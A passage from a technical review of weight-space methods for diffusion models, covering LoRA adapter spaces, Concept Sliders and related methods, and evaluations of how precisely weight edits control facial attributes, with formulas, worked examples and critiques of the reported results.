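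They also scored each direction on adapters left out of the regression. The score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen adapter with the attribute ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. "Male" and "eyeglasses" scored highest and gave the cleanest edits, "gray hair" was close behind, and "oval face" scored much lower and produced hardly any visible change. The agreement between scores and edits matters because, with only 5,734 training adapters in 79,872 dimensions, many different directions reproduce the training labels. Only performance on new adapters shows that a direction reflects a real pattern.

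Those scores are optimistic because of the split by adapter described above. If the researchers drew their sample at random, then for a test adapter of somebody with six adapters, there was a 37 per cent chance that the training set contained another of that person's adapters.

Combining the latent codes of faces works less consistently than we would expect in a flat space. The midpoint of the codes for two people, A and B, gives a clean blend, and A + 2B gives a face dominated by B, but A + B fails. Grävinghoff and colleagues say that A + B leaves the natural range of the codes. A + 2B normally goes even further outside that range, so this can't be the whole explanation.

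### What can 120 dogs show?

In the dog space, a linear classifier that uses all 119 dimensions can fit any labels. It has 120 unknowns, which are 119 coefficients and a constant. Choosing a value for each of the 120 breeds gives 120 equations. These equations have a solution for any choice of values if the adapters are in general position, which here means that they need all 119 dimensions.

Keeping fewer components helps only if the reduction is large. Thomas Cover published a formula in 1965 for the number of ways in which a flat boundary can split N points in general position in d dimensions:

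2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are 2ᴺ possible labellings. For 120 breeds, a flat boundary can produce about 5 per cent of these labellings with 50 components, half with 59, and about 98 per cent with 70. For 197 types of car, it takes about 98 components to reach half. A perfect fit would start to be informative at 40 components, where fewer than one random labelling in a thousand is separable.

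The face collection looks safer, but how much safer depends on how much the adapters of the same person differ. 64,974 unrelated adapters in 10,000 dimensions would be far too many for a random labelling to be separable. But if all the adapters of one person sat at nearly the same point, the classifier would only have to separate 9,256 clusters, which it could do in 10,000 dimensions for any labelling of the people. Real adapters fall somewhere between these two cases. Testing on people who are absent from the training set avoids the problem.

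For dogs, one could fit the "wavy hair" direction on 119 breeds, apply it to the one left out, and repeat this for every breed. Directions fitted to shuffled labels would serve as the control. If the real direction reliably made hair wavier and the shuffled ones didn't, this small collection would be enough to show that the attribute is organised in the weights.

### Can one read attributes from new people's adapters?

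In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained 10,177 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, one for each person in CelebA, so no person is repeated. They used 21 real photographs per person. They also trained 11,788 adapters, each on a single photograph of a bird. They then trained a network to predict the attributes of an adapter's subject from the adapter's weights alone, and held out a tenth of each collection for testing.

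These adapters have rank 8, which makes the ambiguity between A and B much worse than at rank 1. For any invertible 8 × 8 matrix G, the pair BG and G⁻¹A has the same product as B and A. W2T gets rid of this freedom by applying a singular value decomposition to the product:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₈u₈v₈ᵀ

Each v is a direction in the layer's input, each u is a direction in its output, and each σ is the strength of the connection between them. Every version of the same update gives the same decomposition, apart from the signs of the vectors and ties between σ values. A transformer takes these parts as input and makes the prediction. The table gives the average AUC in per cent, where 50 is equivalent to random guessing.

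| Network | How it treats the weights | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward network | raw A and B | 51.60 | 47.81 |
| Convolutional network | raw A and B | 60.66 | 50.22 |
| Vision transformer | raw A and B | 49.11 | 50.41 |
| GLNet | layers that respect the symmetry | 89.53 | 69.84 |
| W2T | decomposed update | 89.64 | 73.72 |

The score of 89.64 for unseen people is strong evidence that an adapter's update contains readable information about the face. The evidence is weaker for rare attributes. The F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, is 75 per cent when all predictions count equally but 50 per cent when all attributes count equally. For birds, the score with attributes counted equally is only 18 per cent. The result doesn't establish that the updates have a low dimension or a flat shape, because W2T applies a trained nonlinear network to the whole update.

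The near-failure of the raw weights contrasts with w2w, which finds its attribute directions in raw weights with a simple linear classifier. The collections differ in several ways, including that the w2w adapters have rank 1 and all come from one recipe, whereas Han and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of training steps. The contrast suggests that raw coordinates are comparable only under favourable conditions, and that the flat w2w space may depend on how uniformly its adapters were made.

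Han and colleagues also took networks trained on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on adapters for version 1.5 without further training. W2T's score hardly changed, at 89.23. The two base models are very similar, so this gives little evidence of how the networks would perform on adapters for a newer generator with a different design.

### One space for many styles

Kaushik and colleagues propose that networks of the same design share a low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of what they learn. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if faces lay on one manifold and dogs on another, because adapters for unrelated subjects then shouldn't all fit the same small space.

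For their test on SDXL, Kaushik and colleagues used public style adapters, which imitate painters and film directors, or materials such as origami and stained glass. They rebuilt each adapter from 16 components fitted to the other adapters. Over ten styles, the average CLIP score was 19.73 for the original adapters and 19.83 for the rebuilt ones. Six styles scored slightly higher after rebuilding and two slightly lower, and the biggest change was 0.48. They suggest that the projection may remove noise. Nearly equal scores could also mean that the CLIP score is insensitive to these styles, so it would help to have scores for SDXL with no adapter, or with an adapter for the wrong style. The sample pictures appear to keep their styles.

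Each component in w2w is a direction for a whole adapter, but the 16 components in Kaushik and colleagues' work describe much smaller pieces. They take each layer separately and treat every row of A and every column of B as a point, which then needs 16 coefficients. A rank-1 face adapter has 64 adapted matrices with two vectors each, so the same treatment would reduce its 99,648 parameters to 128 × 16 = 2,048 coefficients, not to 16.

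Because of this difference, both findings can be true. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for separate regions for faces and dogs, or for a style adapter at right angles to the face adapters, as the "Pixar" one nearly is. But the shared subspace weakens the stronger claim that the low dimensionality comes from the concept. If adapters for origami, Monet-like landscapes and a film director's lighting all fit the same few directions in each layer, then some of the low dimensionality comes from the base model or the training method, and we would expect to find it for almost any subject.

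If the face and dog adapters share a base model and training recipe, one could test this using the released files and little compute. The test would project the dog adapters onto the face basis and measure how well they fit. If they fit about as well as adapters for new faces, the space is mostly one of adapters in general, whereas a poor fit would mean it is specific to faces.

Kaushik and colleagues tested what happens outside the subspace, but on adapters for a language model, Mistral-7B. They fitted the subspace to 500 adapters for different tasks. Adapters rebuilt from the leading components performed well, even on tasks left out of the fit, while those rebuilt from the leftover components performed drastically worse. The same test on the SDXL styles would show whether the 16 components hold the part of the weights that matters for style.

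### Where could the structure come from?

The adapters in each collection share a base model and a training recipe, and they were often trained on similar pictures. Any of these could make their weights alike.

A shared base model combined with similar pictures has a well-understood effect. For small changes, a network behaves approximately like its linear version around the base weights θ₀:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + φ(x) · (θ − θ₀)

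φ(x) is the gradient at the base weights, the list of rates at which the output for input x changes with each weight. Kaushik and colleagues prove that in this linear version, ordinary gradient training can only move the weights along weighted sums of these gradients. The face adapters all learn from portraits with the prompt "[v] person", so their gradients are similar and their updates should fall into overlapping directions. The linear approximation is rough for a LoRA adapter, whose update is a product, but it makes orderly clouds of adapters much less mysterious. It also doesn't make the structure unreal. If the gradients for bearded faces resemble one another, a beard direction in the weights is exactly what one would expect.

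Kaushik and colleagues' main theorem bounds the error in estimating a shared subspace from a limited number of models. They point out that it doesn't imply that a small shared subspace exists, which has to be tested experimentally.

A shared starting point is a more troubling explanation, because it can create order in the weights that has nothing to do with the pictures. B starts at zero, and A usually starts as random numbers. With plain gradient descent, the first training step leaves A unchanged and sets

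B = −η g Aᵀ

where η is the step size and g is the gradient for the full weight matrix. Two adapters that need exactly the same change g get different Bs if their As started differently. If they start from the same A, their coordinates are comparable from the beginning, and they also retain a common part that training never had to discover. This could help to explain why raw weights work for w2w and fail for Han and colleagues.

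A shared starting point may also account for part of the Mistral result. Most of the variance there lies in 16 or fewer directions per layer, and the adapters have rank 16, according to their names. If all 500 had started from the same A and moved only a little, its 16 rows alone would produce about 16 leading directions in the A matrices. The match may be a coincidence, but it would be easy to check whether the adapters shared an initial A. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that they describe the stored matrices, and that the same analysis of the products BA would avoid the ambiguity. HY-WU similarly reports that adapters trained directly for two different tasks overlap near their starting point.

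Shared adapter initialisation can't explain low-dimensional structure in complete sets of weights. Kaushik and colleagues trained nine ResNet-50 image classifiers from separate random weights on different datasets. They then rebuilt each of five classifiers from subspaces fitted to the other eight, keeping 80 per cent of the variance, and average accuracy fell only from 81.00 to 77.91 per cent. The result was similar for 20 StyleGAN2 image generators, most of them trained on very different subjects, and their average Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, barely changed.

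But these experiments concern structure on a much smaller scale. Each point is a single filter of a convolutional layer, and a 3 × 3 filter has only nine numbers. Trained filters tend to have certain patterns among those nine numbers, but this has little bearing on whether whole face adapters form a manifold. The finding also comes from separately trained models, so it can't show that concepts occupy readable directions inside one pretrained diffusion model.

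The W2T scores are harder to attribute to a shared initialization, because the decomposition removes the arbitrary choice of A and B and the attributes of unseen people can still be read from the result. The updates themselves therefore have structure, but it is still unclear how much of the flatness and low dimension that w2w found would remain in them. One could largely settle this by training LoRAs on the same few hundred people twice, once from a shared initial A and once from separate ones, and running PCA on both the products BA and the raw weights.

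## Can concept directions in the weights be found without training thousands of models?

The w2w face directions come from about 65,000 adapters. Other methods get directions from a single pretrained model and train a few dozen adapters at most, or none. If a method trains new weights until the picture changes as intended, however, the training may have created the direction rather than found it. A direction calculated from the pretrained matrices alone would be better evidence that the model already had it.

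### One direction from three prompts

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train one LoRA adapter for each attribute. An age slider needs a neutral prompt, such as "person", a positive one, "old person", and a negative one, "young person". The frozen base model predicts the noise in the same noisy image once for each prompt, and the training program combines the predictions into a target:

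target = ε(neutral) + η [ε(positive) − ε(negative)]

The program then trains the adapter until the adapted model, given only the neutral prompt, predicts this target. The first term keeps the output a picture of a person. Subtracting one prediction in the bracket from the other cancels most of what old and young people have in common and leaves the difference between them. The number η sets the size of the shift the adapter learns.

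The formula follows from asking for images in which old age is more probable and youth less so:

P_new(X | person) ∝ P(X | person) × [P(old | X) / P(young | X)]^η

By Bayes' rule, P(old | X) equals P(X | old) P(old) / P(X), so P(X) cancels in the ratio of P(old | X) to P(young | X). Taking the gradient of the logarithm with respect to the image X then removes P(old) and P(young), which don't depend on X. This leaves the gradient for "person" plus η times the difference between the gradients for "old" and "young". A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to the negative of such a gradient, so noise predictions can be combined in the same way.

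A single pair of prompts can bring in unwanted attributes. If the base model drew more men for "old person" than for "young person", the difference between the predictions would include some maleness, and the slider would learn it. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add up the differences over several pairs, each naming a group that the edit should leave alone. For age, they put the same race name into both prompts of a pair, so it cancels. Over 2,500 images, the age slider changed the person's apparent race or gender in 10 per cent of images with this addition and 36 per cent without it. Low rank helped too. Without the low-rank limit, 19 per cent of the images changed in race or gender, and LPIPS rose from 0.06 to 0.23.

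After training, the user sets the strength of the edit with the adapter's scale α. A negative value reverses the edit, so one adapter can make people older or younger. Gandikota and colleagues report that raising α has the same effect as retraining with a larger η. The objective above trains the edit only for positive α, so reversing it depends on the model responding roughly linearly to small changes in its weights.

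The edit depends on when the adapter is applied as well as on its weights. Gandikota and colleagues leave the adapter off for the first denoising steps, while the picture's layout forms, and then turn it on. Turning it on after about 15 to 25 per cent of the process gave the best balance between a strong edit and a preserved layout.

Some attributes are hard to put into words, so a second version of the method learns from pairs of pictures from before and after a change. It trains the adapter with a negative sign on the "before" pictures and a positive sign on the "after" pictures, so the adapter learns to reverse the change when its sign is flipped. A slider made this way increased the average eye area 2.75-fold across its range.

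Gandikota and colleagues also trained a slider away from "poorly drawn hands". Raters judged the hands distorted in 62 per cent of 150 pictures from SDXL, and in 22 per cent when the slider was added with the same prompts and noise. The slider was trained using prompts alone, without photographs of good hands, so the base model must already have been able to draw better hands than it usually did.

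### Sliders since 2023

Concept Sliders is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. *CASL* (2026), a study of interpretable features in diffusion models, compares its method with sliders on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Following the original implementation, it uses rank-4 sliders that leave the cross-attention layers unchanged. The w2w adapters change those layers, so one can't directly compare the coordinates of an age slider with those of a w2w age direction.

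Some successors to the slider need less storage or computation. Sridhar and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Prompt Sliders for Fine-Grained Control, Editing and Erasing of Concepts*, learn a vector for the text prompt instead of an adapter, which reduces storage per concept from at least 8,922 KB to 3 KB. *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026) uses a written program to propose directions in the 32 key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4's cross-attention layers. A numerical optimiser then sets how far to move along the first four directions.

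Other papers extend sliders to new models and media. *Text Slider* (2025) extends LoRA sliders to video, and *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska et al., 2026) adapts Concept Sliders to music generators. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains a small adapter that switches the lights in a scene on or off depending on the sign of its scale. The adapter is trained at both +s and −s, so the method doesn't rely on the negative side working without training.

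The most informative successor, *FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025), requires no training. It calculates the Concept Sliders target directly from the frozen model at each denoising step, which takes three predictions per step instead of one. The paper compares the two methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten concepts and 100 sliders for each.

| | Concept Sliders | FreeSliders |
|---|---|---|
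| Range of change in the concept (higher is better) | 2.54 | 2.85 |
| Unevenness of the steps (lower is better) | 0.276 | 0.283 |
| LPIPS from the original picture (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| Training per concept | 22 minutes | none |
| Time per generation | 6.5 s | 9.5 s |

The difference in range is small compared with the reported spread of about 0.8 in each score. Skipping training saves time overall only up to about 440 generations, so a trained slider still makes sense for an attribute used constantly. Prompt Sliders, the 3 KB method, had a range of only 0.079 in the same comparison.

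Ezra and colleagues also found that equal steps along a slider's direction in weight space don't produce equal changes in the picture. An age slider may skip several decades between two settings and then barely change over the next few. Each concept also stops responding at a different scale. For "smiling", the useful range extended to 8, while the usual evaluation of Concept Sliders stops at 3. To correct for this, they measure the change at several scales and fit a curve that spaces the steps evenly. This nearly doubled the overall score in some cases, but it takes 31 minutes per concept, longer than training a slider.

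### Several directions from one prompt

Someone has to name an attribute before they can train a slider for it. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead finds directions from the model's own pictures. It starts with one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and generates about 5,000 images from different starting noise. At each denoising step, it estimates the final picture and converts that estimate to a vector with CLIP, the network behind the CLIP score. PCA on these vectors finds the main ways the monsters differ.

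They then train one rank-1 adapter for each principal component. The training program compares the picture's CLIP vector with and without the adapter, and minimises

1 − cos(Δφ_i, v_i)

Here Δφ_i is the change adapter i causes, and v_i is its assigned component. PCA components are orthogonal, so each adapter has a different target. Without this objective, many adapters duplicated one another or did nothing useful.

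This keeps the effects of the sliders distinct in CLIP's space. The loss doesn't constrain the angles between the adapters' weights, and two sliders can still overlap if training doesn't reach its targets. The directions also depend on the encoder. When Gandikota and colleagues applied PCA to the estimated pictures instead of their CLIP vectors, the sliders changed colour, texture and shape rather than meaning. With FaceNet, the prompt "person" gave directions for age and appearance that also worked on police officers, athletes and dogs.

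Most of the experiments used SDXL-DMD, a version of SDXL that needs only four denoising steps but produces less varied images. Finding 64 directions took under two hours on one A100, or less than two minutes each. Gandikota and colleagues also show examples for SDXL, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX Schnell, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net.

The diversity test used 2,500 pictures per concept, each generated with three randomly chosen sliders out of 32 switched on. These pictures differed more from one another than the base model's did, according to DreamSim, a learned measure of visual similarity, while their CLIP scores stayed about the same. The greater variety is almost guaranteed, because training pushes the 32 sliders in perpendicular directions. The user study is more informative because people also judged whether the variety was useful. The table shows how often they preferred the SliderSpace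 pictures.

| Compared with | More diverse | More useful | More creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-DMD | 72.4% | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| SDXL-DMD with prompts expanded by a language model | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Full SDXL | 65.3% | 61.2% | 59.2% |

Another test took a general set of 64 sliders, trained on 8,000 varied prompts, and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is how far a set of generated pictures is from a reference set. The sliders lowered FID from 15.52 for SDXL-DMD to 12.12, close to the 11.72 of full SDXL. FID should have risen if the sliders had added variety by producing strange pictures. But some of the variety may have come from the prompts for the training pictures, which a language model had expanded with more detail.

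Gandikota and colleagues tested SliderSpace on art with the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" and compared the pictures with ones made from a hand-compiled list of 4,388 artists that SDXL can imitate. Ten SliderSpace directions matched that collection as well as 64 Concept Sliders did. Users found the SliderSpace pictures about as diverse as those prompted with real artists' names (preferred in 54 per cent of comparisons) and somewhat more useful (63 per cent).

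The directions have no names, so Gandikota and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, label each one from example pictures. They note that the labels are sometimes wrong. The model labeled one direction "Black Lab Technician", though the pictures could equally well show a scientist.

### Reading directions from the pretrained weights

*Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing* (Anand, Vali and colleagues, 2025) calculates editing directions from a pretrained model's weight matrices, without generating any images. This is the most direct test so far of whether concept directions can be read from the weights.

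They look for the small change in a self-attention layer's input that most changes its output. If n is a direction of length 1 in the space of image features, a step along n alters the queries by W_Q n, the keys by W_K n and the values by W_V n. After several simplifications, the expected size of the change in the output is proportional to

‖W_Q n‖² + ‖W_K n‖² + ‖W_V n‖² = nᵀCn, where C = W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K + W_VᵀW_V

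The direction that makes this largest is the leading eigenvector of C, and the later eigenvectors give further directions at right angles to it. Suppose the features had only two numbers, and C had 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing the first number would alter the queries, keys and values three times as much as changing the second by the same amount, so the method would return the direction that changes only the first.

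To make an edit, Anand and colleagues add αn to the layer's input while denoising from 80 to 50 per cent of the noise schedule. The weights don't change, so the edit is activation steering, even though the direction comes from the weights.

The derivation has two problems. First, it assumes that the features are "white" early in denoising, meaning that they vary equally in all directions and independently of one another, and that the queries, keys and values calculated from them are white too. If all of these were white, the three matrices could only rotate or uniformly scale the features, so C would be a multiple of the identity matrix and no direction would stand out. Second, the order of multiplication is inconsistent. Anand and colleagues write features as rows, so each product in C should be reversed, and they use both orders for W_V. The two orders generally have different eigenvectors,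 so a reader can't tell from the formula alone which directions the experiments used.

The argument for the method therefore depends on the generated images. Anand and colleagues tested unconditional diffusion models, which take no text prompt. Each model generates one kind of image: faces, cats, cars or rooms. In the face model, the leading eigenvectors changed age and gender, and later ones changed expression and smaller regions of the face. In the other models, the eigenvectors changed pose and shape.

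The scores cover 105 cases, all of them faces, with seven directions applied to each of 15 images. The identity score was 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the best of four existing methods. A CLIP-based score for whether the picture changed in the intended direction was 0.75, compared with 0.65. Finding and applying a direction took 3 seconds, compared with 79 for the fastest alternative. This is a 96 per cent reduction, although the paper claims 60 per cent.

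The experiments lack a control with random directions. The leading eigenvectors are chosen because they should have a large effect on the layer, and a model that only generates faces can hardly respond to a strong push except by changing the face. Age and gender are among the most visible differences between faces, so other strong pushes might change them too. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) includes such a control for directions found by PCA in a model's activations. Those directions changed pose and gender, while random ones of the same size hardly changed the picture. A control for the eigenvectors should also include random directions scaled up until they change the picture just as much. If these produced muddled changes and the eigenvectors produced clean ones, that would be good evidence that the matrices separate the attributes.

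Even a clear success would leave text-guided models untested. In Stable Diffusion, much of the prompt's influence comes through cross-attention, which the models studied here don't have. Anand and colleagues leave extending the method to text-guided models for future work.

### Mixing a small set of adapters

Manor and colleagues mix their 32 jointly trained adapters to copy a change from an example pair of pictures to a third picture. An encoder turns all three pictures into a query vector q, and each adapter i has a learned key vector k_i. The mixed update is

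ΔW = e₁B₁A₁ + e₂B₂A₂ + … + e₃₂B₃₂A₃₂, where e = softmax(q·k₁/√d, …, q·k₃₂/√d)

and d is the length of the vectors. The softmax makes all 32 coefficients positive and makes them add up to 1. The mixture is therefore always a weighted average that lies between the adapters and never beyond them. Each weight matrix has its own set of 32 and its own coefficients.

Choosing a new mixture for each task helps slightly. The best test is a comparison with a single LoRA adapter of the same total size, which is what the method would reduce to if the coefficients never changed. On 100 kinds of edit absent from training, a vision-language model rated how accurately each method carried out the change, on a scale from 1 to 10. The mixture scored 5.94 and the single adapter 5.70. The single adapter preserved the original picture slightly better, scoring 7.99 against 7.87. In direct comparisons, the vision-language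 model chose the mixture 57.9 per cent of the time, and 33 human users also preferred it.

Manor and colleagues conclude that a large set of adapters is important for generalisation. Eight adapters with the same total size did worse, scoring 5.49. However, 16 of the original kind scored 5.95, practically the same as 32, and 64 scored only 5.48. The results support using more than eight adapters, but not the view that more is always better.

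They also tried a function that allows negative coefficients, so the mixture could subtract one adapter from another or go beyond them all. Accuracy fell to 4.49. They suggest the mixed updates became too large and took the model outside the range where it works. But LPIPS also fell, from 0.31 to 0.18, so the pictures changed less than before, which looks more like the edits were too weak. Averaging worked better here than unrestricted addition and subtraction, whereas w2w and Concept Sliders routinely edit in the negative direction.

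Mixing can also lose part of an edit. When the example showed an animal gaining a black collar with a large bell, the model added only the bell.

The method shows that one can train adapters whose averages produce new edits. For adapters trained separately, linear interpolation between the weights of two w2w face models is better evidence.

### Did the model already have these directions?

None of these methods needs attribute labels like those w2w took from CelebA. Each uses a different substitute for the labels and assumes that something different is linear.

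| Method | What it needs | What it treats as linear | Where the direction comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | a few prompts or image pairs, and one training run per attribute | the effect of scaling one weight change | training |
| SliderSpace | one prompt, about 5,000 generated pictures, an image encoder, and one adapter per direction | variation in the encoder's space, and the effect of scaling each adapter | training, towards targets found in the model's pictures |
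| Self-attention eigenvectors | the pretrained weights, and someone to name the directions | the layer's response to a small change in its input | the pretrained weights |
| Mixed LoRA adapters | about 16,000 image pairs covering 208 kinds of edit, with prompts, and one joint training run | averages of the updates BA | training |

A slider trained from prompts gets its whole training target from the frozen model's predictions, so the model could already draw the difference between old and young. FreeSliders confirms this by making similar edits without changing the weights. This doesn't show that the weights contain a direction for age, because the training objective only constrains what the adapted model predicts, and many different weight changes might satisfy it. A slider trained on image pairs shows even less about the base model, because the images can teach the slider something new.

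SliderSpace gives evidence about how varied a model's images are, as measured by CLIP. For example, the prompt "person" produced more variation than "waterfalls", with the 50th component for people about as large as the 20th for waterfalls. But models with quite different weights could generate the same images.

Training the same slider several times from different random starting points could test whether sliders reflect something in the base weights. If the products BA came out nearly the same each time, the base model and the prompts would largely determine the direction. If they differed but made the same edit, the direction would be one of many that training could have found.

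Another test would be to train an age slider on Realistic Vision v5.1, changing the same matrices as the face adapters do, and compare its update BA with the average change in BA when the w2w age direction is applied to many people. If the two agree closely, then three prompts and one training run can recover a direction that w2w needed 65,000 adapters to find.

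## How precisely can a concept be controlled by editing the weights?

Given a collection of adapters, finding the direction for another attribute takes one short calculation. Dravid and colleagues tested how precisely these directions control attributes such as gender, chubbiness and narrow eyes, using the 100 people whose adapters they had held out of the training set.

### From labels to a direction

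The method first reduces each training adapter to its coefficients on the first 1,000 principal components. Let D be the table of these coefficients, with one row per adapter, and let y be the list of labels for one attribute, say 1 for a beard and 0 for none. Least squares finds the list v of 1,000 numbers that minimises

‖Dv − y‖²

An adapter's beard score is the dot product of its coefficients with v. Points with the same score form a flat boundary perpendicular to v, so moving along v is the shortest way to cross from the beardless side to the bearded side.

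The columns of D average zero and are uncorrelated, because they come from PCA, so one can work out each entry of v separately:

v_k = p(1 − p) × (m_k⁺ − m_k⁻) / λ_k

Here p is the share of adapters with the attribute, m_k⁺ and m_k⁻ are the average k-th coefficients of adapters with and without it, and λ_k is the variance of that coefficient across the collection. A component contributes a lot if the two groups' averages differ greatly relative to its variance.

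After scaling v to length 1, one converts it back into weights and adds a multiple of it to a person's adapter:

n = s ⊙ (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v₁₀₀₀w₁₀₀₀)

θ_edit = θ + αn

The directions w and standard deviations s are the ones that define w2w space. The average adapter μ cancels because an edit is the difference between two adapters. Here α is the strength of the edit, not the LoRA scale, which is also written α. The edit changes only the first 1,000 of a person's 10,000 coefficients in w2w space.

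The data released with *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* include the matrix that turns any list of labels into v. Anyone with a label for each of the 64,974 adapters can therefore get a new direction with one matrix multiplication and no training. The labels also determine what the concept means. Grävinghoff and colleagues point out that several CelebA attributes record annotators' judgments rather than observable properties. "Chubby" is probably one of them, so its direction reflects what the annotators took the word to mean.

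### A beard in two dimensions

Suppose there were only two components and four training adapters, and the first component happened to separate men from women.

| Person | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Beard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Man | 2 | −1 | no |
| Woman | −2 | 1 | no |
| Woman | −2 | −1 | no |

The three beardless people average (−0.67, −0.33), which differs from the bearded man twice as much along the first component as along the second. Moving from that average towards the bearded man would mostly make a person more masculine. Least squares instead gives v = (0.125, 0.25), which points twice as far along the second component as along the first, because the collection includes a man without a beard.

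Scaled to length 1, v is about (0.45, 0.89). The four people's projections onto it (how far each lies along this direction) are 1.79, 0, 0 and −1.79. Dravid and colleagues calculate the strength of an edit from the largest projection in the training set, so here α is 1.79 and the edit adds about (0.8, 1.6). A new beardless man at (1.5, −0.5) moves to (2.3, 1.1), close to the bearded man in the table. A woman at (−1.5, −0.5) moves to (−0.7, 1.1), so the edit also makes her somewhat more masculine.

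Suppose an adapter had three weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two components were w₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and w₂ = (0, 0, 1). This step would then add 0.1 × (0.48, 0.64, 1.6) = (0.048, 0.064, 0.16) to the adapter's weights.

### How strong, and with how many components?

The rule for α ties the strength of an edit to the range of the collection. An average person ends up about as far along the direction as the most extreme training adapter, and somebody who already has the attribute ends up further. This is a strong edit, because if the projections followed a normal distribution, the largest of some 64,000 would lie about 4.3 standard deviations above the average. The strength also depends on a single adapter, so one badly trained outlier could change it for everybody. Grävinghoff and colleagues avoid this by setting the strength as a fraction of the length of the person's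 own code.

A user can also choose a smaller α. Dravid and colleagues show sets of pictures in which two attributes, such as baldness and a beard, increase gradually and separately. But the effect on the model is not exactly proportional to α, because the edit changes both of the thin matrices that make up each update. If b and a are the parts of n that belong to B and A, the edited update is

(B + αb)(A + αa) = BA + α(bA + Ba) + α²ba

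The middle term contains the person's own A and B, so the same edit changes two people's matrices in different ways. The last term grows with the square of α, so it matters more in strong edits. For example, with single numbers B = 2, A = 3, b = 0.1 and a = 0.2, an edit with α = 1 raises the product by 0.72, and an edit with α = 10 raises it by 9, which is more than ten times as much. The edited update is still a product of two vectors, so the adapter stays the same size after any number of edits.

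The number of components used to fit a direction affects which attributes it captures. Dravid and colleagues compared goatee directions fitted with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 components. With 100, the direction relied partly on skin colour, because there were too few components to isolate something as small as a goatee. With 10,000, the edit could also change eye colour or clothes. They chose 1,000 by looking at the edited images.

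The formula for v suggests why the larger number does worse. The difference between two group averages contains sampling error, and dividing by λ_k magnifies that error most in the late components, which have the least variance. The error is larger for a rare attribute, because the average for people who have it uses fewer adapters. Inverting a photograph needs the late components because they help make a face recognisable as one person, whereas an attribute direction, such as one for beards, needs only what many people with that attribute have in common. A sharp cut-off at 1,000 may not be essential, though, since the ridge regression used by Grävinghoff and colleagues keeps every dimension and still gives a clean "bald" edit on the raw weights.

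### Against prompts and sliders

Han and colleagues showed that a network can read facial attributes from an adapter's weights, but a direction that predicts a label does not necessarily change the picture, so control needs a separate test. Dravid and colleagues generated pictures of the held-out people from a fixed set of prompts and starting noise, then edited each person in three ways: adding the attribute to the prompt, as in "chubby [v] person"; adding a Concept Slider, trained from contrasting prompts, to the person's model; and applying the w2w edit.

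| Edit | Measure | Prompting | Concept Sliders | w2w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Identity score (higher is better) | 0.39 ± 0.08 | 0.33 ± 0.09 | 0.45 ± 0.09 |
| | LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.30 ± 0.05 | 0.39 ± 0.09 | 0.31 ± 0.03 |
| | CLIP score (higher is better) | 1.98 ± 0.78 | 3.50 ± 0.68 | 4.13 ± 0.59 |
| Chubby | Identity score | 0.29 ± 0.14 | 0.33 ± 0.09 | 0.45 ± 0.09 |
| | LPIPS | 0.41 ± 0.05 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.04 |
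| | CLIP score | 1.12 ± 0.61 | 2.21 ± 0.61 | 2.16 ± 0.51 |
| Narrow eyes | Identity score | 0.52 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.05 |
| | LPIPS | 0.32 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.02 | 0.19 ± 0.02 |
| | CLIP score | 0.17 ± 0.17 | 0.01 ± 0.22 | 0.59 ± 0.19 |

The CLIP scores are probably increases over the unedited picture's score, since scores for a matching caption are usually much higher, around 20 in Kaushik and colleagues' test of styles.

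The w2w edits have the best average in seven of the nine comparisons. Prompting has a slightly lower LPIPS for gender, but its CLIP score is less than half as high, so it altered the picture less partly because it made less of the intended change. In the example pictures, prompting either has no effect or changes the picture drastically. The sliders' CLIP score for chubbiness is 0.05 higher than that of the w2w edits, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

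Chubbiness is the most useful of the three edits for comparing w2w with sliders because both methods made the person about equally chubby, according to CLIP scores. Of the two, w2w kept the face more recognisable, with an identity score of 0.45 against 0.33 for sliders. For gender and narrow eyes, the edits differ in strength as well as in side effects, so it is harder to say which method is more precise at a given strength.

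w2w's advantage in identity scores is clear only for narrow eyes. For gender and chubbiness, its error ranges, which the paper's checklist describes as confidence intervals, overlap with those of both alternatives. The differences could still be real, because all three methods edited the same people, and comparing the scores person by person would remove much of the variation. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

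An identity score of 0.45 is also low in absolute terms, close to the 0.43 for DreamBooth trained on a single photograph in the inversion test. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because that test compared generated pictures with photographs, and an edit of gender or weight is supposed to alter the face. Still, the evidence that w2w preserves identity well is weaker than the evidence that it does so better than the alternatives. The 0.72 for narrow eyes is much more convincing, although that edit also has to change far less of the face. The paper gives figures for only these three of the attributes it evaluated.

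### What did people prefer?

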